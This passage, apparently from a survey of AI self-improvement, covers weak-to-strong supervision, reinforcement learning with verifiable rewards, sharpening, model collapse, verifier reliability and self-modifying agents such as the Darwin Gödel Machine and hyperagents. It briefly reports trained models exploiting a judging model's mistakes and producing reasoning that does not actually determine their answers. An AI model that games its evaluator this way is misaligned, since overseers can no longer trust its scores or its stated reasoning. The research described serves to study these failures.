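The designers supplied the exact rules, a type of network that suits square boards, the search procedure and a lot of computing power. They also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities so it would try moves it would otherwise neglect, much as Ashby had suggested. They did not supply human games or a list of terms like Samuel's. The network formed its own ways of describing a position, including some that grandmasters later studied.

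Most importantly, the rules of Go always determine the winner correctly, which gave the designers a perfect verifier. This matters because a program that plays millions of games will find any flaw in its scoring, as Samuel's remark about giving pieces away suggests. Few problems outside games and formal mathematics have such a verifier.

### Averaging out the teachers' mistakes

Without a referee, a program may have nothing to learn from except people's answers, some of them wrong. It can still do better than the people. Suppose several judges answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right more often than any one of them:

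| Number of judges | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |

The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785. If 101 judges are each right 60 percent of the time, about 61 will be right on average, and the number seldom falls below the 51 needed for a majority. If each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time.

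The judges' independence matters just as much. Suppose they all learned from one textbook, and a mistake in it makes them all wrong on a fifth of the questions. On the other questions, each is right 75 percent of the time, independently of the rest. Each judge is still right 60 percent of the time overall (0.8 × 0.75). But the majority can't be right more than 80 percent of the time, even with a million judges, because voting removes only the mistakes the judges don't share.

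A program that learns from many people can in effect take a vote among them, without anyone organising one. Suppose it learns chess by predicting people's moves, and in some position half of them play the best move, 30 percent play a second and 20 percent a third. A model that imitates them perfectly will choose the moves in the same proportions, and so play no better than they do on average. But its operators can make it favour its most probable move more strongly by lowering a setting called temperature. At half the normal temperature, the proportions become about 66, 24 and 11 percent. Near zero, the model nearly always plays the best move.

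Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that, in a simple setting, a program that imitates its teachers can't beat the best of them unless it lowers the temperature, which makes it choose its most probable answers more often. Otherwise its average score is the average of the teachers' scores, which can't exceed the best teacher's score. At a low temperature, a program trained on a single teacher can beat that teacher if the teacher usually knows the right answer and makes mistakes at random. A program can also combine the strengths of teachers who are good at different things, such as chess openings and endings.

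They tested this on records of human games from Lichess. Each model was trained only on games between players below a certain rating, and learned to predict the next characters in the written record without being given a board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. With a lead of about 450 points, the stronger player would expect to score about 93 percent. Lowering the temperature made a big difference in a few positions and little in most, which fits the idea that weak players lose through occasional blunders and that different players blunder in different ways.

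However, the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' moves were too alike. In positions that came up often enough to compare, moves became less varied as the rating limit rose. A 1000-rated player may be roughly a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but the difference between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players also includes misconceptions that the 1500-rated players share. This explanation is plausible, but there were only three models. None of them got much past 1500, so the limit may instead have been how well a network of that size could play from the written moves alone.

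The improvement is also limited. Zhang and colleagues point out that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. In a crowd of players rated 1000, somebody has already played each of the good moves, and the model only selects them more consistently. AlphaZero could find moves that nobody had played because it learned from the results of games.

### Weak teachers and strong students

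In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried the opposite arrangement, in which a single poor teacher instructs a more capable student. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI models more capable than themselves. As *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) explains, a small model plays the part of the people. It labels a set of examples, making mistakes, and a large model then trains on those labels. Burns and colleagues measured how much of the difference between the two models the student recovered:

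share recovered = (student − teacher) / (large model trained on correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent, and the large model trained on correct labels 90 percent, the student has recovered half of the difference between the teacher and the large model. When the teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, GPT-4 typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, two intermediate models, on language tasks. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed, raised the recovered share to nearly 80 percent on those tasks. Ordinary training recovered only about a tenth of the difference in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

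Burns and colleagues' main explanation is that the student had already learned much of what it needed. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes this as eliciting latent knowledge rather than instilling new abilities. The effect appears even when researchers leave the large model's internal representations unchanged and train only a simple final layer. For example, a large model trained on millions of film reviews can already distinguish praise from complaint. A teacher's labels are enough to train it to report that distinction, even if a fifth of them are wrong. The student then exceeds its teacher, but most of what it learned came from the people who wrote its training text.

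The student has to avoid learning the teacher's mistakes along with the task. Random errors in the teacher's review labels give the student no pattern to copy, but if the teacher labels every sarcastic review as praise, a capable student can learn to do the same.

Theorists have made this precise for simple cases, and *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites several of their proofs. In one basic result, error means the average squared distance from the truth, the student trains only a final layer, and the truth is within the range of what that layer can express. With enough examples,

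student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

where disagreement is also an average squared distance. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the student ends up 0.10 away from the teacher, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has a disagreement of zero and gains nothing. The result doesn't mean that any disagreement is good, because it depends on the student's being able to express the truth in the first place.

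Much of the later work tries to keep the teacher's mistakes out of the training. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) emphasizes checking whether the strong model already knows the answer. *Trust Functions* (2026) estimates, before training starts, how far to trust the weak teacher. *DC-W2S* (2026), on reasoning in biology, selects the most useful parts of a noisy set of labels. Other methods use several teachers. The 2025 work on distribution shifts addresses the problem that people may have to judge material that is unfamiliar as well as difficult, which makes their supervision even weaker. It trains the student on several weak models and learns which of them to rely on.

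Extra teachers help only if they make different mistakes, and a filter helps only if the mistakes look different from correct answers. Small models trained on similar text may meet neither condition, and the same may be true of people. Burns and colleagues warned that human errors could be easier for a future model to imitate than a small model's errors, because the model will have read so many examples of how people think. If nearly everyone holds a misconception, it will appear in both the labels and the student's training text. The student's answers will then match its teachers', and only outside evidence, such as an experiment or the result of a game, can correct the mistake.

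## Training a language model on its own reasoning

A language model can produce its own training examples by attempting problems and learning from the attempts that succeed. This method, combined with an outside check on the answers, has produced much of the recent progress in machine reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities and how much it can achieve without the outside check.

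### The training loop

Suppose one of the model's training problems is to multiply 4,997 by 5,003. A round of training goes like this:

1. The model writes eight solutions with all their steps. It chooses each word partly at random, so the solutions differ.
2. A checker compares each final answer with the correct one, 24,999,991. Suppose two of the eight match.
3. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the two successful solutions more probable and the six failures less probable.
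4. The updated model attempts another batch of problems.

Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced an early version, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), in 2022. It learned only from solutions that reached the right answer. When the model failed, STaR showed it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made a later version famous with DeepSeek-R1, which it trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on a much larger scale. DeepSeek's algorithm also learns from failures. It gives each solution a score called its advantage:

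advantage = (solution's reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the eight solutions above have an average reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A program playing Go against itself doesn't have this difficulty, because one side wins every game.

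The checker tests only the final answer, so two mistakes that cancel out earn the same reward as a sound derivation. The written steps may not affect the answer at all. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut off a model's reasoning at successive points and made it answer immediately. If the answer is already settled after a few words, the remaining steps contribute little. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle, and on 19 of them its reasoning had less influence on the answer after training than before. Where the reasoning had little influence after training, a model trained to answer directly did about as well.

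Some of the gains in accuracy therefore came from shortcuts. The reasoning's influence on the answer reliably increased only on puzzles where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Showing the model a few good solutions before RLVR largely fixed the problem, as did adding a reward for reasoning that affected the answer.

### Better at checking than at solving

A model can get some of the same benefit by judging its own solutions, provided it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Sudoku is a familiar example, since checking a completed grid takes a minute and completing one may take an hour. Song and colleagues define this advantage precisely in *Mind the Gap* (2024). The model answers a set of questions, judges its own answers, and discards or gives less weight to those it judges poor. Then

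generation-verification gap = average true score of the filtered answers − average true score of all the answers

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 40 of them right, and accepts 32 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. Of the 50 accepted answers, 64 percent are right, compared with 40 percent of all the answers, so the gap is 24 percentage points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

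The next step is to train the model on the filtered answers:

gain from one round = generation-verification gap − whatever is lost in copying

A model that learns to reproduce the filtered answers perfectly will be right 64 percent of the time. Whether a second round helps depends on whether the judge repeats its mistakes. If the judge makes the same mistakes every time, it will accept all the remaining wrong answers, since it accepted them before. The gap is then zero and progress stops. If its mistakes were random, a second filtering would raise the share of right answers to about 83 percent. Real models seem to be closer to the first case. In *Mind the Gap*, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds.

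The size of the gap also depends on the task. Song and colleagues found no gap on trivia questions, where recognising the right answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. On sudoku, only the largest models improved, presumably because smaller ones couldn't check a grid reliably either.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) complicates the result on trivia. Davidson and colleagues taught eight models invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures an imaginary disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could recall it, and later training on other subjects damaged recall more than recognition. So there can be a gap between recognising and recalling facts, but mainly for facts the model has seen often enough to recognise but not to recall. The source of the wrong answers probably matters too. Davidson and colleagues mostly asked models to reject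 wrong answers somebody else had supplied, while a model training on its own output has to reject answers it found plausible enough to give.

They also found that after an answer had changed, models gave the new one when asked but still accepted the old one as correct. A model that does this can't filter outdated answers out of its own training data.

### Sharpening

Self-judged training adds no information about the world, so its gains must come from something already in the model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call the process sharpening because it moves probability towards the responses that the model rates highest. In the simplest version, the rating is the probability that the original model gives to the whole response.

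A model's most probable response can be one that it seldom produces. Suppose it begins a solution with "Multiply" 60 percent of the time and then splits evenly between three continuations, so each of those solutions has a probability of 20 percent. The other 40 percent of the time, it begins with "Subtract" and always continues in the same way, so that solution has a probability of 40 percent. Picking the most likely word at each step leads to one of the "Multiply" solutions and misses the more probable one. Calculating the probability of a written response is easy, but finding the most probable long response can take an impractical amount of searching. Training stores the results of the search in the weights, so the model no longer has to repeat the search.

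Huang and colleagues call a model sharpened if it gives the original model's likeliest response a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a small fraction ε of prompts. The number of samples this takes depends on

coverage coefficient = average over prompts of 1 / (original probability of the likeliest response)

If that probability is 1 in 50 on every prompt, the coefficient is 50. If it is 1 in 2 on half the prompts and 1 in 1,000 on the rest, the coefficient is 501, so a few difficult prompts can account for most of its value. In the worst case, any method that only samples responses from the original model and reads their probabilities provably needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes avoid this limit.

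Sharpening improves accuracy only if a model's most likely responses tend to be right. In tests on seven models and six tasks, Huang and colleagues often got better results by drawing 50 responses and keeping the most likely one than by picking the most likely word at each step. But when a model's most likely answer is wrong, sharpening makes the model give that answer more consistently.

### Whether RLVR creates new abilities

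RLVR does bring in information from outside, because the checker has the correct answers. It could still do little more than sharpening if it only made the model repeat solutions that it already produced occasionally. Researchers test this by letting the original model try many times. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

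pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that a model solves 2 percent of the time has a pass@64 of about 73 percent. The model can learn from it through RLVR, although a group of eight solutions will include a correct one only about 15 percent of the time. A problem that the model has no chance of solving (*p* = 0) has a pass@*k* of zero for any *k* and gives no training signal.

Averages over many problems can hide a trade-off. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 5 percent of the time. Its average success rate is 27.5 percent with one try per problem and 98 percent with 64. If training raises the first probability to 90 percent and lowers the second to zero, the one-try average rises to 45 percent, but the 64-try average falls to 50 percent.

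Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that RLVR often improved results on the first try, but with many tries the original models solved about as many problems as the trained ones, and sometimes more. They concluded that models trained with current RLVR methods mostly stay within the original model's limits. Cai and colleagues ran ordinary RLVR on five models with seven or eight billion weights and found a similar average but very uneven results. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition math problems, and AIME is an American math competition with 30 problems a year.

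| Model and test | Solved in 1 try, before → after RLVR | Solved within 256 tries, before → after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 49.8% → 66.4% | 95.4% → 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 9.2% → 12.4% | 73.6% → 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 1.1% → 0.0% | 40.0% → 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 0.0% → 10.0% | 12.2% → 36.7% |

Across all models and tests, the share of problems solved within 256 tries fell by an average of 0.5 points.

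Solving a problem once in 256 tries is weak evidence of ability, though. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would get about 23 percent of them within 256 tries. Some of the correct answers that appear to be lost after RLVR may have been lucky results of bad reasoning. Xumeng Wen and others, cited by Cai and colleagues, judged the reasoning as well as the answers and found that RLVR encourages correct reasoning.

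In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues found that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning let a model solve problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. Short training runs may therefore have made RLVR look more limited than it is.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, suggest that a model could gain new abilities by improving old ones. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model has an independent 30 percent chance of getting each one right. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent. If training raises each step to 70 percent, this rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent.

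In one experiment, researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations in four made-up systems of symbols. In one system, the model combines groups of three letters by adding their positions in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. The researchers then tested the models on problems that required two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed on all 128 tries before training, 22.6 percent became solvable at least one time in eight, and the average success rate on these was about 60 percent. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

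The two sides disagree partly about what counts as an ability. With a success rate of 0.24 percent, a model has a 27 percent chance of solving the problem within 128 tries and a 91 percent chance within 1,000. Someone who allows 1,000 tries can therefore say that the model could already solve the problem, while someone who allows 128 will usually see a new ability. Either way, the improvement matters for training, because a group of eight attempts contains a success about 2 percent of the time at the lower rate and 77 percent at the higher rate. Making easy steps more reliable can therefore produce enough correct solutions to harder problems for the model to train on those problems directly.

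Training a language model on its own reasoning doesn't help if the problem needs a step that the model never takes. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) studies a program that repairs small logical programs. Over 36,864 paired runs, showing the program counterexamples reduced the number of checks it needed but did not change which tasks it could complete. It could complete a new task only when it was allowed to do something the old rules had excluded.

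Cai and colleagues use a teacher model to supply the missing steps. They let the student model try each training problem 256 times, then choose ten problems that it rarely solves and ten that it narrowly fails to solve. The teacher writes solutions to these 20, and the student learns from them before ordinary RLVR. After three rounds, the trained models solved 9.8 percentage points more of the test problems within 256 tries than the original models did. Of 538 cases in which an original model had failed a problem on every try, the trained model solved 226. In 38 other cases, the original model had solved a problem that the trained model did not.

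Some of those gains may come from learning to finish answers sooner. One of the five models solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first try, although its developer, DeepSeek, had reported a score above 80 percent, so the test probably cut off long answers. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR also did slightly better than the curriculum on two of the three tests. And because the method uses a teacher, it is evidence of what a model can do with a little outside help, not of what it can do alone.

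### Training without outside answers

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) removed all outside help and used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. If A says "B and I are both knaves", A can't be a knight, because the statement would then be false. So A is a knave, and since the statement is a lie, B is a knight. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

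The same model wrote the solutions and judged them. Because its verdicts were unreliable, the researchers asked for several on each solution and discarded the solution if the verdicts were too evenly split. They then trained the model to prefer solutions it had accepted to solutions it had rejected. For comparison, they ran the same training with the correct answers as judge. These are the results for Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with four billion weights, on puzzles with two to eight people:

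| Training | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| Own verdicts, one round | 40.7% |
| Own verdicts, with a chance to revise | 42.2% |
| Own verdicts, three rounds | 44.1% |
| Own verdicts, easy puzzles first | 44.8% |
| Correct answers, one round | 46.6% |
| Correct answers, easy puzzles first | 53.3% |

The model improved a good deal without outside answers, but it gained less with each round. The small gain in the third round is doubtful because Qi and colleagues tried four settings for how closely the verdicts had to agree, and three of them made the model worse than it was after two rounds. Choosing the best setting by its test results also uses the correct answers indirectly.

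However, a model's own verdicts could replace some of the correct answers in training. A model that trained on its own verdicts for the easy puzzles and on correct answers for the harder ones reached 53.3 percent, the same as with correct answers for all the puzzles.

The outcome depended heavily on model size. A model with one billion weights barely improved, from 7.8 to 8.4 percent. One with 12 billion weights went from 47.5 to 52.8 percent when it could revise its solutions, almost matching the 53.6 percent it reached with correct answers. So a good enough judge may make outside answers unnecessary on puzzles like these. The gains were smaller on ordinary mathematics, where a flawed argument is harder to spot. After training on 20,000 open-ended questions, the four-billion-weight model rose from 75.8 to 77.4 percent on MATH500.

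Self-training hardly changed the share of puzzles solved within 32 tries, as sharpening predicts. Qi and colleagues interpret their results as sharpening.

### Asking a model to correct itself

A simpler idea is to ask the model to review its answer, without changing its weights. Jie Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models mostly could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make their answers worse. A model that is usually right has more correct answers to spoil than mistakes to fix. If 70 percent of its answers are correct, and on review it fixes a fifth of its mistakes but spoils a tenth of its correct answers, its accuracy falls to 69 percent.

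In one of the later studies in the survey by Chen and colleagues, reviewing a literary translation improved its fluency and style but did much less to correct its meaning. In another, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. They made fewer and fewer substantive changes, but a single outside check in the third round led them to make more. Models do better when a task has explicit requirements that they can check one at a time, such as a word limit.

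The same unreliable judgement can still be useful in training. Qi and colleagues collected several verdicts on each solution and discarded the doubtful cases, whereas a model reviewing a single answer has to act on one verdict. Some developers now train models to revise solutions as well as produce them, so the 2023 result applies mainly to models without such training.

### Model collapse

Repeatedly training a model on its own output can also make it worse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained this way over several generations lose the rare parts of the original data and eventually degenerate. The researchers called this model collapse. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare disease. A sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37 percent chance of containing no mention of it, and a model that learns only from such a sample can't pass knowledge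 of the disease on to the next model. Each generation can lose more information, and later generations don't recover it.

Whether this happens depends largely on what becomes of the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out the case of linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Let *e* be the error of the first model. If each new model learns only from the previous one's output, every generation adds about the same error, and the total after *n* generations is about *n* × *e*. If the new output is added to all the earlier data, each generation has less influence than the one before, and the total is at most

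e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 1.64 × e

After 100 generations, the error has grown a hundredfold in the first case and by less than two thirds in the second. Language models are far more complicated, but keeping the old data also prevented collapse in experiments with them.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model learns from its own text, but a checker selects which text to reinforce, so every round adds information from outside the model. Rare solutions can still disappear, as they apparently did when Llama solved fewer problems within 256 tries after training. Chen and colleagues conclude that loops with no outside input degrade, and that no practical system needs to run one. Nobody has established the minimum outside input needed to prevent this degradation.

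A reliable checker doesn't guarantee stable training. Chen and colleagues describe programming experiments in which the share of problems solved on the first try rose and then collapsed during the same run, sometimes almost to zero. The reward was correct throughout, so the collapse came from how the algorithm updated the weights.

### How far the verifier can be trusted

Self-improvement has broadly followed Chen and colleagues' ranking of verifiers, from the most reliable to the least:

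| Verifier | Main weakness | Results in self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checkers | Few tasks can be stated formally | Systems can practise proving theorems for many rounds without accepting a false proof |
| Software tests and other automatic scores | Wrong programs can pass | New mathematical constructions and faster algorithms |
| Judging models | They favour long answers and their own | Gains at first, then a decline as the trained model exploits the judge's mistakes |
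| The model's own confidence or consistency | Confident mistakes earn the highest rewards | The weakest and least stable gains |

But the tasks with proof checkers also differ from the others in many ways, and mathematics might suit language models for reasons unrelated to checking. The Knights and Knaves experiment is better evidence because Qi and colleagues kept the puzzles and the model the same and changed only the judge. The smaller models did clearly better with correct answers, but the 12-billion-weight model did only slightly better, so the ranking also depends on how competent the judge is at the task.

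The more reliable verifiers cover fewer tasks. A proof checker can't assess an essay, while a language model can give an opinion on anything. But those opinions can be unreliable on hard cases such as research proposals. Twelve leading models were given 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, and they were consistently too optimistic about whether the work was sound. A system trained on such verdicts would learn to write convincing proposals, whether or not the work was sound.

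Some developers therefore train the judge too, sometimes on its own verdicts. Qi and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B judged solutions more accurately after one round of training on its own verdicts, but Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether this approach solves the problem or only moves it elsewhere.

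## Programs that rewrite their own code

When a language model trains on its own reasoning, its weights change, but the training procedure stays as people wrote it. A program can also rewrite the procedure, since code is text it can edit. Judging whether the new version is better is harder than making the change, and designers have tried to do it by proof or by testing.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on self-referring statements inspired it. The machine starts with code for its task, such as controlling a robot, and code that searches for proofs. It also has axioms describing its hardware, its own initial code, what its designer knows about its surroundings, and its utility, which is usually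 the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. It then works like this:

1. The machine carries on with its task using its current code.
2. Meanwhile, the proof searcher generates possible rewrites and looks for a proof that

   expected utility of switching now > expected utility of keeping the current code and searching further

3. If it finds a proof, the machine switches. The rewrite can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

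Suppose the machine earns a reward for each multiplication it completes, and its initial code multiplies 4,997 by 5,003 through repeated addition. Because the axioms specify how long each instruction takes, the machine might prove that long multiplication gives the same answers in far fewer steps, and that switching would save more time over its lifetime than the switch takes.

Schmidhuber proved that each switch a Gödel machine makes to new code is globally optimal, given the machine's utility function, axioms and initial way of searching. The value of not switching includes any better rewrite the machine might find later, so under those assumptions the machine never switches when waiting would be worth more. The proof doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that its final code will be the best possible. If the axioms about the world are false, a switch could make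 things worse.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. One obstacle is how long the search takes. The initial searcher tries small proof-writing programs, and in a binary language each extra bit halves a program's share of the time. A 100-bit program gets one part in 2¹⁰⁰, so finding its proof could take about 10³⁰ times as long as running the program alone. The machine could speed this up by rewriting the searcher, but the slow searcher would first have to prove that the rewrite was worthwhile.

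The more serious obstacle is that useful changes can rarely be proved useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a programming agent. The tool may help one language model but hinder another, depending on their training, and nobody knows how to express that as axioms. Some real improvements are also logically impossible to prove, however long the machine searches.

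Before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber used a more practical method, in which a program changed itself, later checked whether rewards were arriving faster, and undid the change if they weren't. Designers who use language models have returned to this kind of testing.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several rewrites, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a program, it can also work on its own code, provided that there is a way to score improvers:

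score of an improver = average score of the programs it produces on practice tasks

Each round then has three steps:

1. The current improver asks the language model for new versions of the improver's code.
2. Each new version tries to improve some solutions to the practice tasks, and the results determine its score.
3. The version that the current improver selects takes its place.

The practice task was a puzzle about strings of ten 0s and 1s. Each string has a label indicating whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd, but some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the correct labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score rose over one to three rounds. Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers and tried it on five tasks it had not practised:

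| Task | Original improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a set of logical conditions | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| The same puzzle without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Dividing a network in two | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| A string-editing problem | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The new improvers used search strategies such as keeping several good solutions and developing each further. Most of these strategies were familiar from computer science, but GPT-4 applied some of them to language models in ways that researchers published only after its training data ended in 2021.

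With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the improver got worse on average over the rounds. Only 12 percent of the GPT-3.5 runs improved the score by at least 3 percent. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed strategies, such as replacing random pieces of text, that did little harm to a short solution but broke the longer improver. The model itself never changed in these experiments, and a system that modifies itself apparently needs a fairly capable model to begin with.

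### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Self-Taught Optimizer keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad choice affects everything that follows. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of variants instead. It begins with one programming agent, built on a language model with fixed weights, and repeats these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent has some chance.
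2. It examines the records of the parent's attempts at test problems and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming problems, and tests the more promising agents on more.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench (problems from real Python projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). They also ran reduced versions of the system to find out which parts mattered.

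| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, modifies only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Many of the useful changes were ordinary engineering. The starting agent could edit a file only by overwriting the whole file, and one descendant gained a command for replacing a single passage. Later agents made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best one.

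Comparing the full system with the version in which the starting agent makes all the modifications isolates the effect of self-improvement. That version achieved 19 of the full system's 30 points of improvement on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot, so more than half of the gain came from repeatedly asking the original agent for better designs. Letting improved agents make the modifications added about ten points on each benchmark. This difference is probably not due to chance, since three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, although the reduced versions may vary more.

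Some of the improvement on Polyglot was luck. The best agent solved 38 percent of the 50 problems used to select it, but only 30.7 percent of the full benchmark, where the starting agent solved 14.2 percent. This is regression to the mean, since an agent selected for its high score on a small set of problems tends to score lower on a larger set.

The archive also prevents the variants from becoming too alike. If every new agent descends from the current best one, they all inherit its basic design, and the search can't reach a better design if the agents must first get worse. On SWE-bench, the final agent's line of descent included two drops in performance. Chen and colleagues call this loss of variety diversity collapse and list it among the characteristic failures of self-improving systems.

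All of this improvement was in the code around the language model, and its value depended on the model. Zhang and colleagues put other models into the starting agents and the evolved ones:

| Benchmark and model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

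The SWE-bench agent, which had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried over well to both models, but the changes in the Polyglot agent, which had evolved with o3-mini, barely helped the Claude models. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the starting agent raised its score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 14.2 to 35.6 percent, a higher score than 80 rounds of self-modification had achieved. A better score after such a run is therefore weak evidence that the system as a whole reasons better, because the changes may only work around one model's weaknesses.

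### Measuring whether the improver improves

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses programming problems to test self-modification, because modifying an agent is itself programming. This reasoning makes sense, but a good programmer isn't necessarily good at deciding what to change. It also doesn't extend to other subjects, since an agent that learns to write better poems has not learned to edit its own code. People wrote the instructions for proposing the next feature, and the system did not change that part of its improvement procedure.

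Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made the part that makes the improvements editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing an agent that does the task and an improver that modifies the whole program, including itself. They tested hyperagents on predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. After 100 rounds, the hyperagents' median score on paper review was 0.71, compared with 0.59 for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the new tasks by hand. The difference was not statistically significant, but the hyperagents reached their score without being adapted by hand.

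To find out whether the improver had become better at improving, Zhang and colleagues froze it, moved it to a new subject and gave it *k* attempts to produce better agents:

improvement@k = test score of the best agent produced − test score of the starting agent

The new subject was grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. These are the median results with 50 attempts:

| Carried over from earlier runs | Improvement |
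|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Improver only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

This is a much better test than a rising task score of whether the improver itself has improved. The original and evolved improvers had the same number of attempts, neither could change during the test, and the subject was new to both. The evolved improvers had added a memory of earlier attempts and ways to track which changes worked, which are useful in any subject.

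However, the starting agents scored zero only because their answers were in the wrong format, so part of the 0.62 comes from correcting the format. Earlier experience may also help only at first. When hyperagents could keep modifying themselves for 200 rounds, those starting from scratch reached 0.61 and those with earlier experience reached 0.64, which is not a significant difference. When the system started from an expert-designed grader, it raised accuracy on the full benchmark only from 56.1 to 60.1 percent.

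Other successors change how the search chooses its parents or its tests. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. Suppose one agent solves 40 percent of problems but its descendants never get past 41, while another solves 35 percent and has descendants that reach 50. The second is the better parent despite its lower score. The Red Queen Gödel Machine also evolves the evaluators alongside the agents, in stages.

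Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, set a higher standard, under which improving the ability to improve must start a feedback loop that could continue without limit. They conclude that no deployed system has convincingly met it. The hyperagents don't meet it either, since their language models, tasks and evaluation methods stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

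### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training

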